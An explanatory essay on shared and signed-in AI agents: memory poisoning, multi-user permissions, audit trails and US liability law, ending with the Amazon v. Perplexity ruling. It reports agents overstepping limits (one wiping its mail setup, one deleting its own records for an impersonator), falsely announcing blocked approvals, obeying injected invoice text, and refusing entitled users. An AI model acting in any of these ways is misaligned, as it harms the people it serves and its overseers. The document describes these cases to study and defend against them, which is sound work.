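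Filtering what goes into memory is less disruptive. Pulipaka and colleagues gave the models optimised instructions not to save memories on the authority of outside documents. For false memories about the user's preferences and beliefs, this cut GPT-5.5's storage rate from 99.8% to 1.2% and Kimi K2.6's from 95.0% to 6.2%, and the models still saved what users directly asked them to. When the attacker adapted to the instructions, the rates rose to 15.2% and 64.6%. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) also found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory attacks, and that agents that readily save and retrieve memories are better at long tasks but easier to poison.

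Another option is to isolate memories by type of work, so that something the agent learns while booking travel can't affect payments. In Yang and colleagues' mixed runs, planted text crossed from one type of work to another in four of the five systems. Isolation would block that, but it wouldn't stop planted text from working within its own type, where it succeeded more often. For example, a false preference from a supplier's contract would be filed with the supplier records, where the agent would look on Friday.

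For Dana, limiting what a memory can be used for probably makes more sense. Her agent could remember indefinitely how she likes her summaries and which folder holds the invoices, but never take a bank account number or a permission from memory. It would have had to ask her about Northgate on Friday. She would answer a few more questions each month and keep most of the convenience. A false memory could still bias smaller decisions, such as which supplier the agent recommends.

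## One agent serving several people

Lee's request for a payee differs from the booby-trapped invoice because Lee is somebody the agent is supposed to help. An agent that serves a whole office can't treat every instruction from someone other than Dana as an attack. For each request, the agent or the program around it has to establish who is asking, what that person may do and who will see the result.

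### Where the requester's identity gets lost

When Lee types a request in the office chat channel, the chat service links it to the account Lee signed in to. On a service such as Discord, Lee can change the account's display name but not its user ID, so only the ID is good evidence of who wrote the message.

The program that runs the agent then passes the request to the model. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that developers mostly train models on conversations with a single user, and that none of the interfaces they tested had separate roles for separate people. The program therefore has to merge everyone's messages into a single user turn and write a name before each. These names are ordinary text, so Lee could type "Dana:" on a new line within a message, and unless the program caught it, the model would receive what looks like a request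 from Dana.

Forwarded messages are ambiguous even when the sender is correctly identified. If Ana forwards an email from Ben and adds "can you deal with this?", the chat service can confirm that Ana sent the message but not that Ben wrote the email. Ana has arguably adopted the email's instructions, though she may not have read all of it. On a shared machine, the agent may have no name for the person typing, because anyone who sits down at the unlocked desktop uses the same agent window.

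The agent often reaches other systems through a service account, which belongs to a program and is the same for everyone the agent serves. The office wiki would then receive every request from "office-agent" and check only what that account may do. If the agent works in Dana's session instead, every request arrives under Dana's name, and the wiki checks only what Dana may do, even when someone else made the request.

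*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) traces the confused deputy problem in agents to the fact that the person who asked, the model that chose the action, the program that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate. If several people share the agent's memory, the agent may also save a note while working for Ana and retrieve it for Ben without either name attached.

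### Three rules for Ana and Ben

Suppose the program does know who is asking. It still needs a rule for what the agent may do on that person's behalf. In this example, the agent has every permission that anybody in the office needs:

| | Read HR files | Read the wiki | Write tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ana | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | Yes | No |

Under the full-authority rule, the agent uses all its permissions for anyone who asks. Under the common-authority rule, it uses only the permissions that it shares with the requester:

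Agent ∩ Ana = {read the wiki, write tickets}

Agent ∩ Ben = {read HR files, read the wiki}

A reply in a channel that both of them read needs a further limit, because it may contain only what each of them may see:

Agent ∩ Ana ∩ Ben = {read the wiki}

The last limit applies to the contents of the reply. It shouldn't stop the agent from opening a ticket for Ana just because Ben is in the channel and can't write tickets himself.

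| Request | Full authority | Common authority, private reply | Common authority, reply to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana asks for the holiday policy on the wiki | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ana asks for Priya's salary | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Ben asks for Priya's salary | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Ana asks for a ticket about the printer | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ben asks for a ticket about the printer | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |

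Full authority blocks nothing in this table, and it makes the agent a confused deputy twice, when Ana gets the salary and when Ben gets his ticket. The problem gets worse as the agent becomes more useful. If the firm gives the agent access to the payroll system so it can help the payroll clerk, everyone else in the office gets access too.

Common authority prevents that, but it also blocks some work the firm wants done. Suppose someone has to open a ticket for each laptop a departing employee must return. Ana can't ask the agent to do this because the names are in the HR files, which she may not read, and Ben can't because he may not write tickets. Without an agent, Ben would look up the names and give Ana the few she needed. With full authority, the agent could do the whole job in seconds, which is presumably why people configure agents that way.

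The rule is stricter for shared replies, because each additional reader can only reduce what the agent may say. In a channel of 40 people, it may be able to quote the wiki and little else. It can answer Ben privately instead, which solves most of the problem. If it replies in the channel, somebody who joins next month may also be able to scroll back and read the answer.

### Whose data may enter the answer

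Ben's question about Priya's salary shows why verifying the speaker isn't enough. Ben is who he claims to be and is allowed to read the HR files, but if the agent replied in the channel, it would also disclose the salary to Ana.

Siu and colleagues' framework separately checks whether an instruction comes from an authenticated source (source authorization) and whether the resulting flow of information respects everyone's permissions (data isolation). In their example, user A may read A's calendar but not B's. If the agent can read both, it can still reveal B's appointments when answering a genuine request from A. Surapani and colleagues likewise keep one record of who gave authority to whom and another of where each piece of content came from and where it can go. They argue that a system needs both to decide whether to allow an action.

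The agent can also disclose information without quoting it. Suppose Ana asks for the earliest time she can meet Priya. If the agent checks the HR files, finds that Priya is on medical leave until 2 November and suggests 3 November, Ana has learned something from a file she isn't allowed to open. Under the common-authority rule, the agent wouldn't have read the file for her. Applying the rule when the agent reads is therefore safer than letting the model read everything and trusting it to leave out the right parts.

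Yang, Zhu and colleagues tested how well models do when trusted in this way. They gave each of 26 models a resource to guard, such as a salary database, and a list of the people allowed to have its contents. Simulated colleagues, played by another model, then asked questions over up to ten rounds. Some falsely claimed authorization, applied pressure or used role-play. The privacy score measures how well a model withheld information from people not on the list, and the utility score measures how well it served those who were.

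| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol protected private information partly by refusing people who were entitled to it. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth, so a model that passes a single test question may still disclose private information in a longer conversation.

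The presence of authorized colleagues had opposite effects on two models. GPT-5.2 leaked nothing when they were in the conversation, but leaked in about 32% of episodes when it was alone with the attacker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better alone with the attacker, scoring 89.6 compared with 78.3 when colleagues were present. The offices and staff were simulated, so these rates are weak evidence about any real office. But no model was perfect on both scores, and a conventional program can keep Ana's requests away from the HR files without relying on the model's judgement.

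### Agents that obeyed the wrong person

In the salary database test, the model had a list of who was allowed what. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied agents with much looser arrangements. They set up six agents using OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, and gave them memory, email accounts, access to a Discord server and almost unrestricted control of their own virtual machines. Each agent had an owner who set it up and administered it. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail.

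The agents did most of what non-owners asked. Two of them, running Claude Opus 4.6, listed and transferred files and ran commands for a researcher without involving their owner. A researcher claimed to be short of time and told another agent, Ash (running Kimi K2.5), that a list of emails would be quicker to filter. Ash gave him a file with the sender and subject of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the text of the messages, Ash supplied nine that didn't concern him.

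The refusals seem to have depended on how suspicious a request sounded. One agent refused to extract a social security number from an email, but when the researcher asked for the entire email instead, the agent disclosed it, including the number, a bank account and medical details. A rule based on permissions would have blocked both requests, because the researcher had no right to the email.

The test of a false owner shows what happens when a display name stands in for an identity. Ash's owner was called Chris. After Ash had refused a researcher's requests for information about other users, the researcher changed his or her display name to "Chris" and tried again:

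1. In the same channel, Ash noticed that the Discord user ID hadn't changed and refused.
2. In a new private channel, Ash had no record of the earlier conversation. It accepted the name and started to carry out requests that only an owner should make.

The researcher posing as Chris had Ash delete the files containing its memory, tool settings and records of the people it had dealt with. The researcher also renamed the agent and reassigned administrative access.

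The user ID was as available in the second channel as in the first, but nothing required Ash to check it. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions, but note that this wouldn't help on platforms without such an ID. The check would be more reliable if the program around the model compared the IDs before passing on a privileged request, because it wouldn't depend on the model remembering an earlier conversation.

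*Agents of Chaos* describes individual cases and gives no failure rates. The researchers were looking for failures, but they also describe some attempts to cause them that didn't work, including one in which agents refused to help forge an email. A commercial team assistant would probably have fewer permissions than the agents in this experimental setup, but the false-owner case still applies to any agent that identifies people by their display names.

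### What one user leaves behind for another

One person's words can affect another's work even when nobody lies. In *No Attacker Needed* (2026), Yang, Li and colleagues studied what they call unintentional cross-user contamination, in which an agent takes something that was right for one user and wrongly applies it to another. In their example, a hospital employee asks for the number of patients last year and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent saves this definition. When a colleague later asks the same question but means the calendar year, the agent answers 2 instead of 0.

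They wrote 34 such conventions, all reasonable in their original setting, and paired each with up to three related tasks for a later user. The agent, running GPT-4o, could do every task correctly without the earlier conversation. They ran each pair three times. The tests used two hospital databases, where the agent shared a memory between users, and a simulated Slack workspace, where it could see everyone's past messages.

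| Setting | Contaminated runs | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III hospital data | 60% | 41% |
| eICU hospital data | 71% | 33% |
| Slack workspace | 57% | 6% |

The second column of figures shows the results when a model removed personal conventions from each conversation before it was saved. This worked well on chat messages. In the hospital systems, the agent also saved the program code from earlier answers, and the cleaning removed the sentence about rounding to whole numbers but left the rounding in the code. In the eICU data, nearly all the failures were confident wrong answers, which the later user would have had no particular reason to check.

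The rates are high partly because the researchers chose conventions that would cause errors and later tasks that were likely to retrieve those conventions. GPT-4o is also an old model. But newer models still sometimes act on other people's preferences, even when those preferences are labeled. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), agents received preferences labeled with each user's name and were told that the current user's preferences took priority. Some still followed a stranger's preference for business-class flights or adopted another programmer's naming rules.

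Access control doesn't solve this problem. Even if Ben is allowed to know how Ana counts a year, the agent would be wrong to count his that way. The agent needs to record whom a saved convention applies to, as well as who may read it.

Shared memory is more dangerous when it contains passwords. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) pooled 763 logins in one memory. The logins belonged to the 99 users of AppWorld, a simulated set of shopping, email and payment services. When an agent worked on a task, the five notes it retrieved included another user's login for 84.7% of the services it needed. Yet agents almost never used these logins. DeepSeek's model used them in none of 60 runs when the notes were written as descriptions of past sessions, and in 3 of 60 when they were written as facts about the current user.

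The danger appeared when the researchers replaced the user's login with one other person's, worded as if it were the user's. Each of the seven models acted in the other person's account in at least 28 of 35 runs and changed something there in 4 to 15 runs. Agents seldom checked whose account they had entered. In one run, an agent bought the earbuds its user wanted with another person's saved card and passed all nine of AppWorld's tests for the task. The shop's records would show that the card's owner bought them, though she had no part in the conversation and nobody had tried to steal from her.

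A few words made a large difference. When each note began with the owner's name, as in "Earlier session for Norman", the number of runs that used the wrong account fell from 92 to 1 out of 305. Other measures did much less:

- A label with the owner's name at the end of the line cut misuse by Grok 4.7 from 28 runs to none, but by Claude Sonnet 5 only from 31 to 28.
- An instruction to use a login only if it belonged to the requester cut DeepSeek's misuse from 31 runs to 13 and Sonnet's from 31 to 25.
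- A wrong name largely undid the benefit. When the notes named the requester as the owner of somebody else's login, the two models used it in 13 and 19 of 35 runs, and in up to 32 with another wording.

So and colleagues conclude that the memory system should take the owner's name from the authenticated session in which it saves the note. They present this as a second layer of protection behind separate storage, the only memory arrangement that kept other people's logins out of the results entirely. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which any of three measures could stop one user's entries from reaching another: a separate store for each user, filtering by owner during the search, or an ownership check on the search results.

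Separate stores also keep people from benefiting from each other's work, which is the main reason to share an agent. If Ana teaches the agent how to file a ticket with the printer company, it should be able to use that knowledge for Ben too. *Always-On Agents* proposes that writing something to shared memory may keep or narrow its intended audience but never silently widen it. Under that rule, what Ana teaches the agent in private would stay private until she chose to share it. Passwords should probably not be in any of these stores.

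### Conflicting instructions from equals

Suppose a third colleague, Carla, has the same permissions as Ana. Ana asks the agent to close the printer ticket, and ten minutes later Carla asks it to keep the ticket open until the engineer has visited. The common-authority rule allows both requests. If the agent carries out each one as it arrives, Carla's request prevails because it came later, and Ana may never find out. If they had used the ticket system themselves, Ana would have seen Carla's name on the reopened ticket, but when the agent uses a service account, she sees the agent's name on both changes.

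Most of the evidence on conflicting instructions concerns people of different rank. In another test by Yang, Zhu and colleagues, each simulated employee had an authority level from 1 to 10, and instructions from the person with the higher level took precedence. For example, a chief executive might order a project stopped while an engineer asked to continue it. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out its instructions correctly 94.2% of the time when they were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted, and nearly all the models showed some decline. In these cases the models had to apply a ranking they were given, but there is no such ranking between Ana and Carla.

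Scheduling a meeting is closer to their situation because every participant's wishes count equally. The best model found a time that suited all the required participants in 80.1% of cases. The researchers then gave four older models the same participants and calendars, but had one organizer speak for everybody. Success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. GPT-5.2, for instance, went from 63.0% to 94.4% when availability was known from the start. Much of the difficulty therefore came from keeping track of several people, and comparatively little from the timetable itself.

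However skilled the agent is, it can't get the right answer for Ana and Carla, because the firm hasn't decided whose wish counts. The firm could rule that whoever opened a ticket may close it, or that the agent must ask both people before it reverses an instruction. Yang, Zhu and colleagues recommend basing authority on explicit rules about ownership, delegation and consent that users can contest. Models may not always put such rules ahead of their own assumptions. When the prompt included a rule that authority followed task ownership, but junior employees held most of that authority, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 63.6%. The other three models in that test weren't affected.

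Until there is a rule, the agent should at least avoid settling the matter with an irreversible action. Ash, the agent in *Agents of Chaos*, agreed to keep a secret that a non-owner had emailed to it. It had no tool for deleting a single email, so with the non-owner's approval it wiped its local email setup. The owner had to reinstall it, and the email with the secret was still on the mail provider's server.

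### When one person asks and another approves

Many offices deliberately split a decision between two people. Ben, who can't open tickets, might ask for one in the channel, and Ana might reply "fine, go ahead". If the program can verify that the reply came from Ana's account, it seems reasonable to treat the ticket as her request and open it on her authority. A message from Ben that claims "Ana says it's fine" should carry no authority. Models don't reliably make that distinction. When So and colleagues added an unverified claim that pointed to a named person's account, one of the two models they tested acted in that account in 9 of 10 runs and the other in 8 of 10, compared with none of 10 without the claim.

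The approval also has to cover the exact action. Ana might approve a ticket about a printer, and Ben might then edit his message to ask for something else. A researcher in *Agents of Chaos* exploited a similar weakness by persuading Ash to adopt a set of rules for the Discord server, stored in an online document that the researcher could still edit. Ash kept only a link to the document in its memory. When the researcher later added new rules, Ash followed them and tried to shut down other agents and removed people from the server. An approval should therefore refer to a fixed copy of what the approver saw.

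Now suppose that Ben's ticket would include a detail from the HR files. Ben may read the detail and Ana may write the ticket, but letting the agent combine their permissions would give it full authority again. Ana can't approve the release of something she isn't allowed to see, and showing her the ticket to check would itself disclose the detail. Ben's right to read the file doesn't necessarily include a right to publish it. Somebody with authority over the HR files would have to approve showing the wording to everyone who can read tickets, and Ana's approval would cover only the opening of the ticket.

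A shared agent can also defeat a rule meant to require two people. Suppose Dana's firm lets Lee propose a payment but requires Dana to approve it. If the agent works in both of their signed-in sessions, it could propose the payment as Lee and approve it as Dana, perhaps because an invoice contained instructions to do both. The accounting site would receive valid requests from two accounts, and its log would look as if the firm's safeguard had worked.

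## Audit records and legal responsibility

The accounting site's log doesn't show which of the four histories led to the entry "dana added a payee", but other records might. The program that runs the agent may have kept a trace, the chat service has the messages people sent, and the invoices are probably still in the firm's inbox. With all of these records, an investigator can often work out what happened. Courts and banks have to decide who is legally responsible for the action, and the law sometimes lets them do so without finding out who caused it.

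### Evidence for each history

An investigator would expect to find roughly this under each history:

| Record | Dana clicked | Dana told the agent | An invoice steered the agent | Lee told the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's trace | No request to submit the payee form | A request to submit it | A request to submit it | A request to submit it |
| Messages to the agent | Dana's request for a summary | Dana's second request, for the payee | Only the request for a summary | Lee's request from earlier that morning |
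| Pages the agent read | Ordinary invoices | An invoice from the new supplier | An invoice with instructions and a bank account | Ordinary invoices |
| Agent's memory | Nothing about the payee | Nothing about the payee | Nothing, unless the agent saved the instructions | Lee's request, kept for later |
| Approval record | None | Dana's approval, if the agent asked | None, or one Dana gave without noticing | None, or one Dana gave without noticing |

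The trace is the best evidence of who performed the action. If it contains a request to press "Save payee" one second before the site logged the new payee, Dana almost certainly didn't click the button. The two times come from different computers, so the investigator first has to compare their clocks using an event that both computers recorded.

A trace without that request supports the first history, but it excludes the other three only if it covers everything that could have acted in Dana's browser, including scheduled jobs and any second agent. Showing that a trace is complete is much harder than showing that it contains a particular click.

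The trace of clicks looks the same in the three histories where the agent acted, so the investigator needs the other records to find the instruction. The bank account number may be the most useful clue. Suppose it appears in white text on a white background in one invoice, but not in Dana's or Lee's messages. Dana couldn't have read it in the invoice, which suggests that the instruction came from there. Even then, she might have copied the number from the agent's summary and clicked the button herself.

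Sometimes an action has two possible causes. Lee might have asked the agent to add Harlow Print as a payee on the same morning that it read an invoice from Harlow Print with hidden instructions to do so. If both gave the same account number, the firm could rerun the task in a test account, first with only the invoice and then with only Lee's message. If the agent adds the payee in 18 of 20 runs with only the message and in none with only the invoice, Lee's message is much more likely to be the cause. However, the test measures what the agent tends to do and can't replay what it did that morning.

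A saved note to "add this payee next time" supports the fourth history only if the program stored Lee's user ID with it.

An approval record shows that somebody pressed "approve" in Dana's chat. It shows what that person approved only if it includes the text on the screen, with the account number. A saved approval such as "always allow" doesn't show that Dana did anything on the day the agent acted.

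### The agent's own account

The agent's explanation of why it added the payee is weak evidence, because the model generates it in the same way as any other text, from whatever is in its context. If the conversation is still open, that context includes the invoice. In a new conversation, it contains only what the program retrieves. In both cases, the model has no access to a separate record of what made it choose the click.

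The invoice can therefore distort the agent's explanation as well as its action. If the hidden text claimed that Dana had already agreed to the new payee, the agent may well report that she had. Agents also make false reports when no one has asked for an explanation. In Hossen's study, two agents announced approvals that the service had blocked.

An investigator can still use the agent's summary as a lead. If it mentions a particular invoice, the investigator should read it. The summary is also direct evidence of what the agent told Dana. If it included "added Harlow Print as a payee" and she didn't object for a month, that bears on her responsibility, whoever caused the click.

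### What tamper-evident logging adds

A trace is usually an ordinary file, so anyone who can write to it can change it later. That might include the firm, the provider or an agent that controls the desktop. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher posing as the owner had an agent delete its own records.

In a tamper-evident log, later changes become detectable. The usual method relies on a hash function, *H*, which turns any data into a short code. Nobody can feasibly find different data that produce the same code. The program computes a code for each entry from the entry itself, *e*<sub>i</sub>, and the code before it:

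*h*<sub>i</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>i−1</sub>, *e*<sub>i</sub>)

If somebody deletes entry 40, the codes for all later entries no longer match. That person could recompute them all, so the firm has to send the latest code regularly to somebody outside its control. If it does this every hour, an editor can rewrite at most the last hour of entries without leaving a mismatch.

The codes establish only that the entries haven't changed since the program wrote them, not that they were true or complete. The swapped screenshot in Liu and colleagues' demonstration would pass every check, because the program would have recorded a false picture and kept it unchanged. A click that the program never recorded would also leave no gap in the chain.

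Comparing the trace with the site's log can reveal missing entries. If the site received 14 form submissions during the session and the trace contains 13, either Dana made the other one or the trace is incomplete. If the program writes each entry before it acts, a crash can't leave an action without a record.

Security engineers often want a log to provide non-repudiation, meaning that a party can't credibly deny an action the log attributes to it. Digital signatures are the standard tool, but a signature shows only which secret key produced it. If the key is on Dana's laptop and any program there can use it, a signed entry ties the action to the laptop, but Dana can still credibly deny that she performed it.

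### What a detailed record costs in privacy

A trace this detailed records much more than the payee. Each screenshot shows whatever was on the page, so screenshots from a morning's work on invoices may also include customers' addresses, a colleague's sick note and a message from Dana's doctor. Fraud can take months to discover, so the firm has a reason to keep the whole trace for a long time. Anyone who can read the trace can read everything the agent read, including files they have no right to open. In the shared office, Ana shouldn't investigate an incident by reading the agent's screenshots of the HR files.

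People may object to much less detailed records than these. On 27 November 2026 two Californians filed a proposed class action against Perplexity, according to IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits*. They allege that its Comet browser sent the company the full address of each page they visited, even after they had switched off access to their browsing history and when they had not opened its assistant. The allegations concern page addresses, not screenshots, and no court has ruled on them.

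An audit log can store less by keeping a hash of each page the agent reads instead of the page itself. Anyone who still has an invoice can then show that it is the one the agent read. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, and a computer can quickly hash them all to find the match, so the program has to mix in a secret random number before hashing short items like this. The method also fails if nobody kept the original, and an attacker can easily take down a web page.

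A sensible compromise would be to keep full copies of the documents that led to a change to a payee, an access right or a payment, and only codes for everything else. The program would have to identify those documents at the time, and it would sometimes miss one, particularly if the agent had read it days before the change.

### Denial works both ways

If Dana added an accomplice's account herself, she can blame the agent, and nothing in the site's log would disprove it. She could also prepare a better defence by sending the firm an invoice with hidden instructions and then asking the agent to summarise it. If the agent followed the instructions, the trace would show the agent's click, the invoice would contain the instruction, and Dana's messages would contain nothing suspicious. All three records would support the third history. Proof of an injection therefore doesn't clear the user, and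 an investigator could expose Dana only by finding out who sent the invoice and who controls the bank account.

Companies, in turn, can blame the user. The agent's provider can point out that Dana chose "always allow", and the accounting site can cite terms that make customers responsible for whatever happens in their accounts. Both arguments may be fair, but these companies also tend to hold the records Dana would need to answer them, and the provider may decide how long to keep a trace. When a record is missing, it matters who was supposed to keep it, and a provider that deleted the trace shouldn't benefit because Dana can't prove what was in it.

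People inside organisations seem less inclined to blame the user. In a survey reported in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), only 6% of respondents said the person who started the task is responsible when an agent does something unintended, while 28% named security or IT teams, 25% developers and 18% business or product owners. Another 15% were unsure.

### How many organisations can tell agents from people

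The Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit industry body, conducted the survey online in January 2026 with 228 IT and security professionals. Aembit, which sells identity and access management for AI agents, commissioned and paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

Respondents described how their agents identify themselves when they act, and could give more than one answer:

| Identity the agent uses | Share of respondents |
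|---|---|
| An application or workload identity | 52% |
| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
| An identity of its own | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

Dana's agent belongs in the fourth row, and an office agent with one service account for everybody belongs in the second.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) announced the best-known result, that 68% of organizations couldn't clearly distinguish what agents did from what people did. In the report itself, 32% could distinguish them "very clearly", and the 68% is everyone else, which would include an organization whose records are clear most of the time.

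In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to their context or to whoever initiated them, though only 25% agreed strongly. Both results can be right, because a firm may be able to trace an action once it knows that an agent performed it, yet be unable to pick the agent's actions out of an ordinary log. Respondents may also have been optimistic. Both figures measure their confidence, since the survey didn't test whether they could sort an actual log.

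Even a random sample of 228 people would leave a margin of error of about six percentage points on the 68% figure, and people who answer a survey about AI agents probably aren't typical. The survey's sponsor also sells a remedy for the problem, as does Strata Identity, which commissioned an earlier survey in which 84% doubted that they could pass an audit of agents' behaviour or access (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). These surveys are decent evidence that agents commonly borrow accounts, but they don't reliably measure how often that leaves an incident unexplained.

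### Rules that tie an account to a person

Some regulations depend on each account belonging to one user. The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, requires hospitals, insurers and many of their contractors to give every user of a system with electronic patient data a unique name or number for identifying and tracking that user. These organizations must also record and examine activity in those systems. The rule defines a user as a person or entity with authorized access, and it has no provision about an agent working inside a nurse's session.

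If a nurse asks an agent to collect test results for her 12 patients and it opens a thirteenth patient's chart by mistake, the log shows that the nurse opened 13 charts. The hospital has arguably complied with the letter of the rule, because it gave her a unique identifier. But it still can't tell whether she looked at the extra chart, and hospitals dismiss staff for reading charts out of curiosity.

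If every nurse's requests went through one service account instead, the log would correctly show that the agent opened the charts, but the hospital couldn't track the nurses without a second record of who made each request. This setup is much harder to reconcile with the rule.

### Contracts made by an agent

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted, governs many agreements that people make by computer. Under section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. The official comment adds that a person's acts include those of an electronic agent, which it describes as the person's tool. Section 14 allows programs to form a contract even if nobody knew what they did or reviewed the terms.

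These provisions suit a program that reorders paper when stocks run low. They fit less well if Dana asks her agent to compare laptops, but text on a review site makes it order eight. The shop would argue that her tool placed the order, so the order was her act. Dana would argue that the person who wrote the text acted through her tool. The shop probably has the stronger argument if it had no reason to suspect anything, because the comment treats the tool's acts as its owner's and the shop couldn't see what had influenced the agent. If the shop itself had planted the text, the law of fraud should let her avoid the contract.

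Section 9 lets the parties prove in any manner whose act it was, including by showing how effective a security procedure was. If Dana was sharing her session with an agent, a court would give her login too much weight by treating it as proof that she placed an order.

Section 10 lets an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's program cancel the result if the program gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, she reports it promptly, and she gives back what she received. That could protect Dana if she typed 80 instead of 8 at a shop's checkout. It probably wouldn't protect her if her own agent typed 80, since the section covers errors made by the individual.

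### Payments made with credentials the user handed over

Regulation E, which implements the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers consumers' accounts, so it would apply to Dana's household account but not to her firm's. It treats a transfer from a consumer's account as unauthorized if someone else initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit. A consumer who reports a lost or stolen card or code within two business days of discovering the loss is liable for at most $50. If the matter goes to court, the Act requires the bank to prove that the transfer was authorized.

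If a consumer gives someone a card, code or other means of access, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorized until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. The official commentary applies this exception even when a relative or co-worker exceeds the authority the consumer gave. If Dana lends her brother her card to withdraw $50 and he takes $500, she bears the loss.

The regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so the agent itself can't be the one who initiated a transfer. That leaves several candidates when planted text makes Dana's agent send money from her household account:

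| Who initiated the transfer | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Dana, with the agent as her tool | Not unauthorized, so Dana bears the loss |
| The agent's provider, to which she gave her login | The exception applies, so Dana bears the loss |
| The writer of the planted text | Unauthorized, so the bank bears most or all of it |

The third reading seems fairest, and the commentary gives it some support by treating a transfer as unauthorized if a thief obtained the means of access by fraud or robbery. But the writer of planted text never obtains Dana's card or code. The second reading is more plausible for a cloud browser, where Dana types her password into the provider's form, than for an extension in her own Chrome. Her protection could therefore depend on which product she uses, and few customers would think of that before paying a bill.

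Her firm's payments would generally fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, another model law that the states have adopted. If the bank and the firm agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith, the firm can be bound by a payment it never authorized. The firm can avoid this liability by proving that the payment wasn't caused by anyone it had entrusted with such payments, or by anyone who got access to its systems or obtained the security details from a source it controlled. If text in an invoice led the agent to the wrong payee, the firm would have to argue that steering an agent doesn't count as getting access to its systems, and it would need the trace to make that argument.

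### Amazon v. Perplexity

The first US appeals court case about an agent in a user's signed-in session was a dispute over shopping. Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's computer and has an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

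Amazon told Perplexity both before and after Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use its store. Amazon wanted a label in the browser's User-Agent string to show when the agent was active, so that it could block the agent. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) recounts that Perplexity chose not to add one.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The CFAA prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information from it. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. It barred Perplexity from using agents to access Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked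 by the Platform* (2026). Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 ruling against a company that kept collecting data from Facebook, with users' permission, after Facebook had told it to stop. About a week after the injunction, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals suspended it while Perplexity appealed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026).

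Perplexity mainly argued that none of its computers had accessed Amazon's. It said Amazon sent its pages to the customer's browser, and the Assistant worked on what the browser displayed. It also argued that any intent to reach password-protected pages, such as the checkout, belonged to the customer, who had asked for the purchase. Perplexity compared the Assistant to autofill entering an address, according to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026).

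Amazon replied that autofill doesn't navigate a site. Perplexity's servers directed the Assistant through the store, so Amazon considered the Assistant's actions Perplexity's own. It also accused Perplexity of covertly entering private customer accounts and creating security risks. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*, Perplexity called the suit an attempt to protect advertising, since agents "don't have eyeballs" to see it.

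Outside groups filed briefs as amici, who advise the court without being parties. In *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Mozilla, the AI research group EleutherAI and two others argued that Comet's users access Amazon's servers and Perplexity doesn't. According to EFF, the court later wrote that this explanation described the system "most clearly". The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute also supported Perplexity in *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). They urged the court to reject Amazon's broad interpretation of the laws, as the Knight Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* explains. Trade associations for retailers, news publishers, software companies and airlines also filed briefs.

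At the oral argument, Judge Eric Tung suggested another analogy, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers. He thought much of the case depended on finding the right one, according to Stockopedia.

### The ruling of 4 August

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction, holding that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all. The judges reached this conclusion in two steps, according to Wilson Sonsini.

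The Ninth Circuit first found that only the user's browser, not Perplexity, communicated directly with Amazon's servers. It then considered whether Perplexity had used the Assistant as a tool to gain access. It concluded that the user accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help, and that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves amount to access. The Assistant could not have accessed Amazon itself under the CFAA, because the statute applies to persons and the court described the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

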